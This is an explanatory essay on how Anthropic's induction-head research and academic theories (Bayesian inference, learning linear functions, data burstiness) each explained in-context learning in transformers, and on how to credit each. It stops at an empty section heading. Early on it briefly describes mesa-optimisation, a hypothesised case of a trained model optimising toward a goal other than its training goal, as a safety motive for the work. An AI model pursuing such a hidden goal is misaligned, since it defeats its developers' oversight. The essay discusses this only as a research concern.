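# What safety labs and academia each contributed to understanding in-context learning

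## In-context learning and the two groups that studied it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to get better at a prediction or a task by using information in its prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets). For example, if someone types a few English phrases with their French translations and then one more English phrase, the model supplies the French. The ability drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, a model from OpenAI. It was puzzling because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text, not to learn from examples.

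From 2021 on, two groups of researchers tried to explain in-context learning. One group was worried about risk from AI. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that a model which adapts to its prompt is harder to predict after a long prompt. They added that such adaptation would be an obvious place for "mesa-optimisation", a hypothesised case in which a trained model itself runs an optimisation process, possibly towards a goal other than the one it was trained on. The other group had ordinary scientific reasons. Xie, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University wrote in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that it was unclear what made in-context learning possible, and hoped that an answer would help people improve the training and prompting of models.

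People disagree about whether the safety-motivated work brought forward results that were coming anyway or raised questions that academic researchers would not have asked. The difference matters a lot to someone who funds research or is choosing what to work on. If universities would have found the same thing a year later, a safety grant only made the finding arrive a year sooner, but if no university group would have looked, there would have been no finding without the grant. The difference between what people knew, and when, and what they would have known without the work is usually called its counterfactual contribution. Nobody can observe how research would have gone without Anthropic in 2021, so the evidence has to be indirect (publication dates, independent rediscoveries, who used whose results).

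### Tokens, loss and attention heads

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The Dursleys" makes four tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the last of them "leys". At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The loss at that position is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

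in units called nats. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 there, and at a probability of one tenth the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the weights to bring the average loss down over a huge body of text.

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then copies a weighted mix of their information into the current position. The remaining parts of a layer, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process each position separately. An earlier token can therefore affect a later prediction only through attention heads, so anything a model learns from its prompt has to pass through them. The largest GPT-3 model had 96 layers with 96 heads each, which makes 9,216 heads to search.

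Depth matters because a head sets the weight on an earlier position using only what is stored at that position and at the current one. In the first layer, that means the two tokens themselves, so a first-layer head can't pick out the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token. A second-layer head can, if a first-layer head has already copied information about the preceding token into each position. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer transformers never develop much in-context learning and that deeper ones do. Their induction heads, which are in the second layer or later, use this copied information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

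Researchers find out what a head contributes through ablation, which means removing or neutralising the head in a trained model and measuring what gets worse.

### Two meanings of one term

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used "in-context learning" to mean performing a task specified in the prompt. It compared prompts with different numbers of worked examples, or "shots". Zero-shot prompts contain only an instruction, one-shot prompts add one example, and few-shot prompts include as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training, and said that their terms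 should cover both cases.

The other meaning of in-context learning is that a model gets better at predicting text as it gets further into it, even when no one has set it a task. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured the loss at each position of a 1,024-token stretch of text. The loss fell as a power law in the position, so each doubling of the distance into the text cut it by about the same proportion. Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as this fall in loss. Their example is the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. After a certain point in training, the model predicts the "leys" of "The Dursleys" much better, because the name has already appeared in the passage. It also predicts the first "Mrs Potter" worse than before, because "Mrs" has so far always come before "Dursley".

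To get a single number, Olsson and colleagues defined an in-context learning score:

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. More negative means more learning from context, though people often quote the size without the sign. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and checked that other choices led to the same conclusions. In their models the score settled at about 0.4 nats, which means that the probability given to the correct token was, in the geometric average, about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

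The two measures respond differently to model size. Brown and colleagues found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance often grew with model size, and read this as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning. The score used by Olsson and colleagues hardly changes with size, and is about the same for a two-layer transformer as for one with 13 billion parameters. They called this strange and offered a partial explanation: large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so they are already ahead at position 50, and subtracting the loss at that position cancels the lead.

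Comparing architectures gives a second, weaker hint. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, and found that LSTMs did as well on early tokens but fell behind on later ones. Transformers are therefore the better in-context learners by the falling-loss standard. Xie and colleagues tested both on few-shot prompts drawn from a small artificial language and got the opposite ranking. In one setting, an LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy, against 84.7% for their largest transformer, although the LSTM's overall loss was slightly worse (1.35 against 1.33). The two studies used different data as well as different measures, so either could explain the reversal. Olsson and colleagues suspected that the artificial language suited LSTMs.

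Three years later, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this directly in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They ablated heads in 12 models and measured the effect on both the fall in loss and few-shot accuracy. Ablating induction heads mainly reduced the fall in loss, in all but the smallest models. Ablating function vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task shown in the examples, mainly reduced few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that the measures capture "two very different things", and recommended calling the older one the "token-loss difference" to avoid confusion.

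The two groups often mean different things by "in-context learning", which affects every comparison between them. When Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, they meant the fall in a model's loss on tokens later in the context. Most academic theory is about how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), a typical case, examines how transformers learn linear regression tasks this way.

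 The prompt in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* is a sequence

(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N, x_query), with each yᵢ = h(xᵢ)

for some function h that the model has not been told, and the model succeeds if it outputs h(x_query). This is few-shot prompting with the language taken out. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey that covers some fifty studies, likewise define the term by the ability to answer a query correctly given demonstrations. A theory of how transformers infer h from pairs and a claim about which heads lower the loss at token 500 can both be right. They can also both be wrong, but evidence against one is not automatically evidence against the other.

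The two groups overlap somewhat in the meanings they use. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, built a mathematical theory on the falling-loss definition, which *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) also adopts. The definition was still unsettled five years after GPT-3, and other papers favor a broader one. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) counts any use of earlier items in a sequence to predict later ones, provided that the model acquired the ability by training across many sequences, and treats few-shot learning as one case. *Nested Learning* (2025) argues that researchers narrowed a general idea until it described only transformers trained on next-token prediction.

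### Motive, employer and funder

Work can be classified as "safety research" or "academic research" in at least three ways: by its stated purpose, by who employs the researchers, or by who paid for it.

Judged by motive, the induction-head paper is clearly safety research. Olsson and colleagues say their ultimate motivation is the theory that reverse-engineering neural networks might help people be confident that the networks are safe. Judging the paper by employer is less clear, because Anthropic does safety research and also sells language models.

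The paper by Xie and colleagues is academic work by employer and motive, but partly safety work by funder. All four authors were at Stanford, and the stated aim was better pretraining and prompting. The acknowledgements list an award from the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that has funded research on AI risk among many other causes. They also list the US National Science Foundation, Google, Toyota Research Institute and several others, but give no amounts, so Open Philanthropy's share of the funding is unknown.

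Stated motive is the most useful of these for judging what safety concerns added, because it comes closest to explaining why the work was done. Safety-motivated work therefore means research whose authors or organisation give reducing risk from AI as a reason for doing it, wherever they work. Academic work means research at universities or industrial laboratories that its authors justify in ordinary scientific or engineering terms.

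Classifying papers by motive also has a weakness, because authors state their motives for an audience. Five of the Kaplan paper's ten authors and eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 also co-wrote the induction-head paper. Brown and colleagues had justified GPT-3 on engineering grounds, chiefly that collecting a large labelled data set for every new task is impractical. Some of the same people's work therefore counts as academic in 2020 and as safety-motivated in 2022. Their reasons may have changed, or they may only have stated different ones.

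### What a piece of research can add

Suppose the sorting is good enough. "Contribution" still covers several things, and people who disagree about safety research are often talking about different ones.

Research can produce a result sooner than someone else would have. How much that matters depends on what people did with the extra time. A mechanism found two years early is worth a good deal if people used it at once, but almost nothing if nobody read about it until others had rediscovered it.

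A contribution can also be a better explanation than the field would otherwise have had. For instance, it might name particular components where rival explanations only report a correlation, or pass tests that the rivals fail. Judging this requires comparing the explanations themselves, and publication dates help little. The result of that comparison can change years later, as Yin and Steinhardt's work on attention heads shows.

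A safety lab can also contribute by asking a question that nobody else was asking. Olsson and colleagues reported that they saw no evidence of mesa-optimisers in their models. The finding is modest, but a researcher interested only in making prompts work better would have had little reason to check. If the check was worth making, the credit goes to whoever thought of it. Claims to have asked a new question are potentially the most valuable to a funder and also the hardest to verify, because they depend on what other people would not have done.

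People have taken three competing positions on who deserves credit for explaining in-context learning. The first is that safety researchers found the mechanism by examining the model's internals and identifying the parts responsible, while others were still describing the behaviour from outside. The second is that academics were already explaining in-context learning with Bayesian and statistical accounts that did not stem from concerns about AI risk, so the safety labs at most sped up the work. The third is that people, money and ideas moved too freely between the two groups for anyone to divide the credit.

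## The case that safety work supplied the mechanism

The induction head is the main evidence for crediting safety labs. A theory of in-context learning can accurately describe a model's predictions without identifying the parts that produce them. Researchers at Anthropic identified those parts, worked out from the weights how they fit together, and published tests that could have failed and that others could repeat. Their stated reason was safety. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that people keep discovering new capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training. They hoped that reverse-engineering the models would expose such problems earlier. Previous work of this kind had dealt with vision models, and they knew of no comparable project for language models.

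### The two-head circuit

An induction head relies on a previous-token head, an attention head in an earlier layer that attends mostly to the position just before the current one. Together, the two heads form the induction circuit. In interpretability research, a circuit is a group of components that jointly perform one computation.

The earlier example, "The Dursleys", splits into the tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name appears for the second time in a passage, the model has to predict what follows "The", "D", "urs".

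1. At the first "leys", the previous-token head copies information from the position before it. That position now stores its own token, "leys", and also the fact that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head compares the current token with the "what came before" information stored at every earlier position. The first "leys" matches, because "urs" came before it.
3. The induction head puts its weight on that position and copies the token there, which raises the probability of "leys".

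Given [A][B] … [A], the circuit predicts [B]. This rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works even for a name that never occurred in the training data. If the current token hasn't appeared before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. The model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because, at "Mrs", the induction head finds the earlier "Mrs Dursley" and copies the "D".

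A little algebra shows why one layer isn't enough. The weight that a head gives to position j, when the model is at position i, comes from a score

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ

where the query qᵢ is computed from what is stored at position i, and the key kⱼ from what is stored at position j. In the first layer, the score can depend only on the tokens tᵢ and tⱼ and their positions, but induction needs a score that is high when tⱼ₋₁, the token before tⱼ, is the same as tᵢ. Once a previous-token head has written tⱼ₋₁ into position j, a head in the next layer can have a term of the form

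e(tᵢ)ᵀ W e(tⱼ₋₁)

in its score, where e(t) is the vector that stands for token t and W is a matrix made from the weights of both heads. If W gives high values when the two tokens are identical, the head attends to the right place. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because one head supplies part of another head's key.

One-layer models have a cruder way to use their context. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer without MLPs amounts to a table of word-pair statistics plus a set of "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token A makes C more likely right after B. An earlier "keep", for example, can make "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at". But a head stores the link between A and B separately from the link between A and C, so a single head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also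 raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors like this in the weights of their one-layer models. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier tokens, but only into places where those tokens were already plausible from general statistics. The induction circuit doesn't have this restriction, because it predicts whatever followed the current token earlier in the text.

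### How Elhage and colleagues checked it

The description above could be merely a plausible story about what the heads do. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads because their measurements showed them reading more from a first-layer head than chance would predict. They had then looked at where the heads attended in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, but said that one well-known paragraph can't give much confidence about how a head generally behaves. So they ran two further checks on a trained two-layer model without MLPs.

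For the first check, they drew tokens at random from the vocabulary, repeated the sequence three times and fed it to the model. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict such text, because every token is equally likely to follow any other. The induction heads still attended to the token that had come next in the earlier copy, so they weren't relying on memorised word pairs.

The other check used only the weights. If a head copies tokens, then the matrix that carries a token from the attended position to the output should mostly make that same token more likely. Its eigenvalues should therefore be mostly positive, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. The matrix W that matches the current token with the stored previous token should also have mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head on these two measures, and all the induction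 heads were strongly positive on both. They treated this as strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely.

One figure in the original paper later turned out to be wrong. It measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head, and the paper reported that the only significant connection ran from the previous-token head to the induction heads. Chris Olah, who led the project and discovered induction heads, later published a correction. A software bug had made the measure respond specifically to the induction pattern and filter out other connections. In the corrected figure, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head is unchanged, so the mechanism stands, but the connections between heads in even this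 tiny model are more complicated than the original paper claimed.

On its own, the 2021 paper showed only that safety researchers had understood toy models, and it is unclear how much this matters for real language models. The models in the paper had no MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues said that they had had much less success with MLPs, and called this a major weakness.

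### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues tried to close that gap in March 2022 by proposing that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, measured as the fall in loss over the context, in transformers of any size. They hypothesized that in large models these heads also match loosely. Given [A\*][B\*] … [A], such a head predicts [B], where A\* and B\* only resemble A and B. For example, A\* and A could be an English word and its French translation.

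Olsson and colleagues had to redefine induction heads to look for them in large models, because tracing the wiring from the weights was impractical once MLPs were involved. They defined an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and make that token more likely (copying). This made the concept much easier for others to use, but less precise. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a different circuit with the same behaviour, in which an earlier head fetches the position of the previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it. Since 2022, then, "induction head" has referred to a behaviour that more than one circuit can produce.

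Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at many points during training. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLPs. The "full-scale" ones ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. They made six arguments, none of which is conclusive on its own.

Most of the improvement in in-context learning happens in a short window of training. The size of the score stays below 0.15 nats early on, rises to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then levels off. Before this window, predictions largely stop improving after about the 50th token of a text, and afterwards they keep improving. Induction heads form in the same window. The overall training loss curve also has a visible bump there, which is unusual because the curve averages over so many tokens that most new abilities leave no trace in it. Olsson and colleagues call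 this a phase change. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, don't go through it.

More than 75% of the final in-context learning appears during the phase change, but Olsson and colleagues gave several reasons not to conclude that induction heads account for at least that share. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, compared with 200 of each small one, so induction heads may not have formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, even though they seem to have. Something else might also have caused both. Perhaps the phase change is when a model first learns to combine its layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. A constant in-context learning score of 0.4 also doesn't show that the mechanism behind it stays the same, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling and the same gain is harder to achieve from a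 better starting point.

Two smaller worries are that they trained each model only once and that every model trained on a given data set saw the same text in the same order. But they also trained the small models on a data set made only of books and got the same result.

**Changing the architecture.** The "smeared key" experiment is the cleverest part of the paper. If one-layer models fail only because a key contains no information about the preceding token, then adding that information should fix them. Olsson and colleagues altered each head h so that it used a blend of two keys:

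new kⱼʰ = σ(αʰ) kⱼʰ + (1 − σ(αʰ)) kⱼ₋₁ʰ

Here αʰ is a number learned in training, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(αʰ) = 1, the head is ordinary. At lower values, the key at position j partly describes the token at j − 1, so a single head can do what normally takes two.

With this change, a one-layer model went through the phase change, which an ordinary one-layer model never does, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than usual. The experiment included only these two sizes.

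The one-layer result bears on the worry about a common cause, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine and still acquired in-context learning. So small models, at least, needed access to the preceding token rather than a general ability to combine layers. The result doesn't fully isolate induction, since a smeared key would help any mechanism that depends on the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models might have other mechanisms as well.

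Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time and measured the change in the in-context learning score. They repeated this at every training snapshot, for more than 50,000 ablations in all. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most of the other heads individually increased the score, probably because damaging ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for in-context learning to get right.

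The ablations are the strongest evidence in the paper, but they test the induction head and reveal little about the previous-token head. In the published results, Olsson and colleagues deleted what a head contributes to the output of later heads but left intact its influence on where later heads attend. A previous-token head matters to the circuit because it influences where the induction head attends.

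In small models with MLPs, the results were similar but harder to interpret, because MLPs and attention heads can produce in-context learning jointly. Also, when two heads do the same work, removing only one can make it look unimportant. One induction head in the six-layer model had the opposite effect on the score from all the others, and nobody knew why.

No ablations were run on the full-scale models. The compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size, because a larger model has more heads and each test takes longer. So the claim that interested most people, about large models, was not tested with the method that had worked best.

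Olsson and colleagues could examine individual heads in their 13-billion-parameter model. They described three that pass the random-token test and also do something more interesting than copying names.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats passages word for word | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Links words across English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches lines that follow the same pattern | 0.94 | 0.69 |

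To test the pattern-matching head, the researchers wrote lines such as "April fish: 0" and "grey bird: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. After "January bird:", the head mostly attended to earlier lines with a month and an animal, such as "April fish", and not to "grey bird", even though it shares the word "bird". About 65% of the head's attention went to the right places, compared with about 25% if it had been spread evenly across the four equally common kinds of line.

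The translation head is less convincing. It finds the right word in the other language, but its copying score is low, and Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers have to process its output further. They also presented these examples as anecdotal. A few striking heads make it plausible that induction heads do general in-context learning, but don't show how much of it induction heads do.

The remaining two arguments, from the mechanism and from small models, need no new experiment. A head that finds similar earlier cases and copies what followed them works like a nearest-neighbour method in statistics, and such methods improve with more data. A longer context gives the head more cases, so its predictions should get better later in the text. Induction heads must therefore contribute something to in-context learning wherever they exist, but this argument doesn't establish what share of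 it they account for.

To judge how much of the in-context learning in large models comes from induction heads, Olsson and colleagues fell back on the similarity between large and small models. The in-context learning score jumped by about the same amount, in the same period of training, in both. They argued that if the explanation changed somewhere between two layers and forty, the measurements should show some sign of it, and none did. They also suggested why a change might not show. Large models have many more heads, and other kinds of head that depend on earlier heads could form during the same period and together account for more of the in-context learning.

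They graded their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grade in the bottom right corner of the table seems a bit generous. It rests on 14 or 15 snapshots of each of six models, for which nobody had ruled out a rival explanation, and on an extrapolation from models thousands of times smaller. But Olsson and colleagues called the evidence "preliminary and indirect" in the abstract. The case for crediting safety work depends on the left-hand column and on the fact that the claim about large models was definite enough for other people to test, as they later did, so it holds even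 if that grade is too high.

The mechanism may also explain why one-layer transformers don't follow the scaling laws that fit deeper ones, which Kaplan and colleagues had noticed in 2020. Olsson and colleagues suggested that one-layer models differ because they lack induction heads. They didn't test this, but the connection is hard to make without knowing which components are involved.

### Replications

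Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers who were already investigating induction heads to comment, and printed two replications with the paper.

Adam Scherlis reported that his group at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs and reliably found the same pair of heads. To test how well the theory described each head, they replaced the head's actual attention with the attention the theory prescribes, then measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this undid. For the previous-token head, always attending to the token before recovered 99% of the loss. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Allowing the head to match on two preceding tokens instead of one recovered a further 10%.

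The simple account of a previous-token head is essentially complete, but by this measure the rule that defines an induction head accounts for only about 75% of what the head does, even in the easiest kind of model to study. Scherlis noted some fuzzy matching of tokens with similar meanings, which fits the idea that induction heads do more than literal copying.

The other replication came from Tom Lieberum, a master's student at a university in Amsterdam, who applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available model families. Olsson and colleagues report that he found candidate induction heads in both, mostly from the middle layers on. When he gave the models the *Harry Potter* paragraph twice, the clearest of these heads attended from nearly every token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. This showed that the heads aren't unique to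 Anthropic's models. Lieberum looked at where the heads attend and which tokens they promote but didn't remove any, so he didn't test whether they cause in-context learning.

A student with borrowed computing time could do this within a few months of the first paper, which is strong evidence that the concept was useful but weaker evidence about whether someone else would have come up with it. Scherlis described Redwood's work as "inspired in part by Anthropic's work", so it can't count as an independent discovery.

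Other researchers took up the concept quickly. By February 2023, Olah could list further reproductions, a more rigorous analysis of what induction heads compute, and a paper that linked a similar mechanism to learning by gradient descent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters. The survey is about safety, so it may not reflect how much the rest of the field cares about induction heads, but it does show that they were still a standard example four years on.

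### What academics already knew about attention heads

Academics had been studying attention heads for years, which is the obvious objection to this case. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., June 2019) examined the heads of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Three of the four researchers worked at Stanford and the fourth at Facebook AI Research. Their stated aim was to find out what such models learn about language from unlabelled text.

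"What Does BERT Look At?" found attention heads that attend to punctuation-like delimiter tokens, heads that attend to a fixed distance away, and heads that spread their attention over the whole sentence. Some heads tracked grammar with high accuracy, linking verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners. Others linked different mentions of the same person or thing.

This comes close to the induction circuit in two places. A head that attends a fixed distance away is a previous-token head if that distance is one token back, and Olsson and colleagues say researchers already widely accepted that such heads form in many language models. A head that links two mentions of the same thing already does part of what an induction head does, but it attends to the earlier mention itself rather than the token after it. Olsson and colleagues also cite older reports of translation and speech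 recognition models attending to the word they are about to translate or transcribe, which in hindsight looks a lot like induction.

The mathematics wasn't new either. Elhage and colleagues say that most of their observations about transformer structure had already appeared in other papers, explicitly or implicitly, and that their contribution was using those observations for reverse-engineering.

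The catalogue of heads didn't show how the heads were connected. A map of a previous-token head's attention shows that it attends to the previous token, but not that a head in a later layer depends on it to find repeated names. Elhage and colleagues use this as their example of how attention patterns can mislead. Academics had been arguing about the same problem since 2019, when, according to Barez and colleagues, work on visualising attention (by Clark and colleagues, and by Vig and Belinkov, among others) led to a dispute over whether attention explains what a model does. The induction circuit gave that dispute a concrete case, explained from the input tokens through to the change in the prediction.

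Academics, like safety researchers, were looking inside models as well as describing them from outside. Elhage and colleagues say their work differed in its goal. They wanted a complete account of how a model gets from input to output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly wanted to describe what the heads attend to. Worry about hidden dangerous behaviour is a good reason to want a complete account, since a partial one could miss that behaviour, but there are other possible reasons. Researchers in the 1990s also wanted the whole mechanism, long before safety labs existed. Barez and colleagues mention work from that decade that extracted the internal mechanisms of recurrent networks as finite-state automata, which are simple machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them.

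The dates also weaken any inference from academics' failure to find the induction circuit first. Clark and colleagues were writing a year before GPT-3 made in-context learning famous, and they studied a model trained to fill in blanks rather than to continue a text. They had no particular reason to look for a mechanism that predicts the next token from what followed the same token earlier in the text. Academics had both the tools and the motive to find the circuit from mid-2020, about a year and a half before it was published in December 2021.

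## The case that academia was already explaining in-context learning

Xie and colleagues published the first academic explanation of in-context learning in November 2021, a month before Anthropic's paper on two-layer models described the induction circuit. In-context learning in GPT-3 was an ordinary scientific puzzle, and researchers had plenty of reason to work on it even if they had never heard of mesa-optimisation. Many took it up, and by 2025 researchers at universities and at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had theories of what a model infers from a prompt, which training data give it the ability, and when it learns a new task instead of recalling an old one. The reasons they gave for this work had almost nothing to do with AI risk.

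### Working out which kind of document this is

Xie and colleagues started from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts the next word well has to infer from the first few sentences that the text is a biography. Hardly any real document reads like a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", but the same inference still identifies the link from name to nationality, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this account, the model uses the examples to identify which of the patterns it learned in training is in use, rather than to learn a new task.

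To make this exact, they supposed that every training document comes from a hidden concept θ, drawn with probability p(θ). The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which is a chain of unobserved states that each produce a token and then lead to the next state. A language model that has learned this distribution perfectly completes a prompt according to

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

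Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions under each concept, weighting each prediction by the concept's probability given the prompt.

Suppose there are two candidate concepts. The right one starts at odds of 1 to 9, and each example in the prompt is four times as likely under the right concept as under the wrong one. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by four.

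| Examples in the prompt | Odds for the right concept | Probability of the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4:9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16:9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64:9 | 88% |

If the right concept gives "Polish" a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one gives it 0.05, the model's probability for "Polish" rises from about 0.14 with no examples to about 0.80 with three, without any change to the network's weights.

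The difficulty is that prompts aren't documents. In real text, "Mahatma Gandhi" hardly ever comes straight after "German", so every join between two examples is an oddity, and an oddity can count as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept still wins if, for every rival concept,

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

Here k is the number of tokens in an example, and KLⱼ is the average evidence, in nats, that the j-th token gives against the rival. The two terms on the right limit how badly the start of an example and the separator between examples can mislead. This distinguishability condition requires an example to contain more evidence for the right concept than its joins can supply against it. An example that favors the right concept by a factor of 4 supplies about 1.4 nats, so the theorem would guarantee nothing if the joins could mislead by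 a factor of 5 (1.6 nats). When the condition holds, the model's error falls to the lowest achievable level as the number of examples grows. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, even if the extra tokens are in the question rather than the answer.

The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that this distribution includes the right concept. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues built GINC, an artificial language with five concepts and about 10 million tokens of training text. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. When they trained on a single concept, extra examples didn't help. Training on random transitions also failed, so a wide variety of token sequences isn't enough. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts that weren't in the training data.

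GINC also produced some behaviour that the theory doesn't explain. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, and GPT-3 is similarly sensitive to order. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss, but their few-shot accuracy was 81% and 85% respectively. LSTMs outperformed transformers at all three vocabulary sizes, although the LSTMs had 28 million parameters and the transformers had as many as 115 million. These LSTMs have no attention heads, so they can't contain an induction circuit. Their results count against the circuit being the whole explanation of few-shot learning, unless the artificial language simply suits LSTMs.

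### Learning a function the model has never seen

If a model can only recognise tasks from its training, "learning" overstates what it does. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested whether a transformer can do more. They were also at Stanford, and Percy Liang worked on both papers.

For each training prompt they drew a random linear function f(x) = w·x with 20 coefficients and trained a transformer from scratch to predict f at a new point from the preceding pairs of x and f(x). Then they tested it on new functions. Least squares, the best possible method for this problem, needs 20 examples to determine the 20 coefficients and then makes no error. The transformer's normalised squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

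Memorisation can't account for this. The model met 32 million random functions in training, which sounds like a lot, but Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among them would give an error of about 0.2 on a new function. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct functions. It did about as well as before, though the best match would now have given an error of about 0.5. The network must be computing an answer from the examples by some general method. (Other theorists went on to ask whether that method is a form of gradient descent.)

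The same approach worked for harder families of functions. When only three of the 20 coefficients mattered, the transformer used that fact and matched Lasso, a standard method for such problems. It also learned small neural networks from examples, and it learned decision trees from 100 examples better than the usual tree-learning algorithms did.

But Garg and colleagues trained their models specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, using millions of prompts in that format, and nobody trained GPT-3 that way. They showed that a transformer can implement a learning algorithm, but not whether training on ordinary text would produce one.

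### Which training data produce the ability

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that in-context learning arises from some statistical feature of natural data that ordinary machine-learning data sets lack. For instance, words come in bursts, so a surname may appear twenty times in one chapter and in no other book. Most words are also rare, and many have more than one meaning.

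Their experiment used pictures because they made these features easy to control. The Omniglot data set contains 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. The model received eight pictures with their labels, then a ninth picture whose label it had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorising labels in its weights, without using the context. In some sequences, which they called bursty, the ninth picture's character had already appeared three times, so the model could also get the label from the context.

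They then tested the two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they used characters the model had never seen and gave them arbitrary labels, so the model could get the labels only from the context. To test learning in the weights, they used familiar characters that didn't appear in the context.

In-context learning increased with the share of bursty sequences. It also increased when Chan and colleagues raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Burstiness and a large number of rare characters were both necessary. Giving each character several possible labels also helped, as did varying the drawings of each character. They hadn't expected varied drawings to help, since these make the problem harder, but the variation seems to have hampered memorising more than it hampered looking back.

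At first the two abilities traded off, and some models that began by using the context later stopped. Large language models have both abilities, so the experiments were missing something. Chan and colleagues found that when a few characters were very common and the rest followed a long tail (a Zipf distribution), one model could memorise the common characters and still learn new ones from context. The balance was best at a Zipf exponent of about 1, which is roughly the value for many human languages.

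LSTMs of the same size failed to learn in context on these data, the opposite of the result on GINC. Whether a network learns in context therefore depends on its architecture as well as its data, and the effect of the architecture varies with the task. Neither result explains the other.

This experiment is probably the best single piece of evidence for the academic case. It explains why a model would acquire the ability when nobody trains for it, which was what was puzzling about GPT-3. It also fits well with the induction circuit, because when a rare name comes in bursts, memorised statistics don't help a model predict it, but copying from earlier in the text does.

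### When recognition turns into learning

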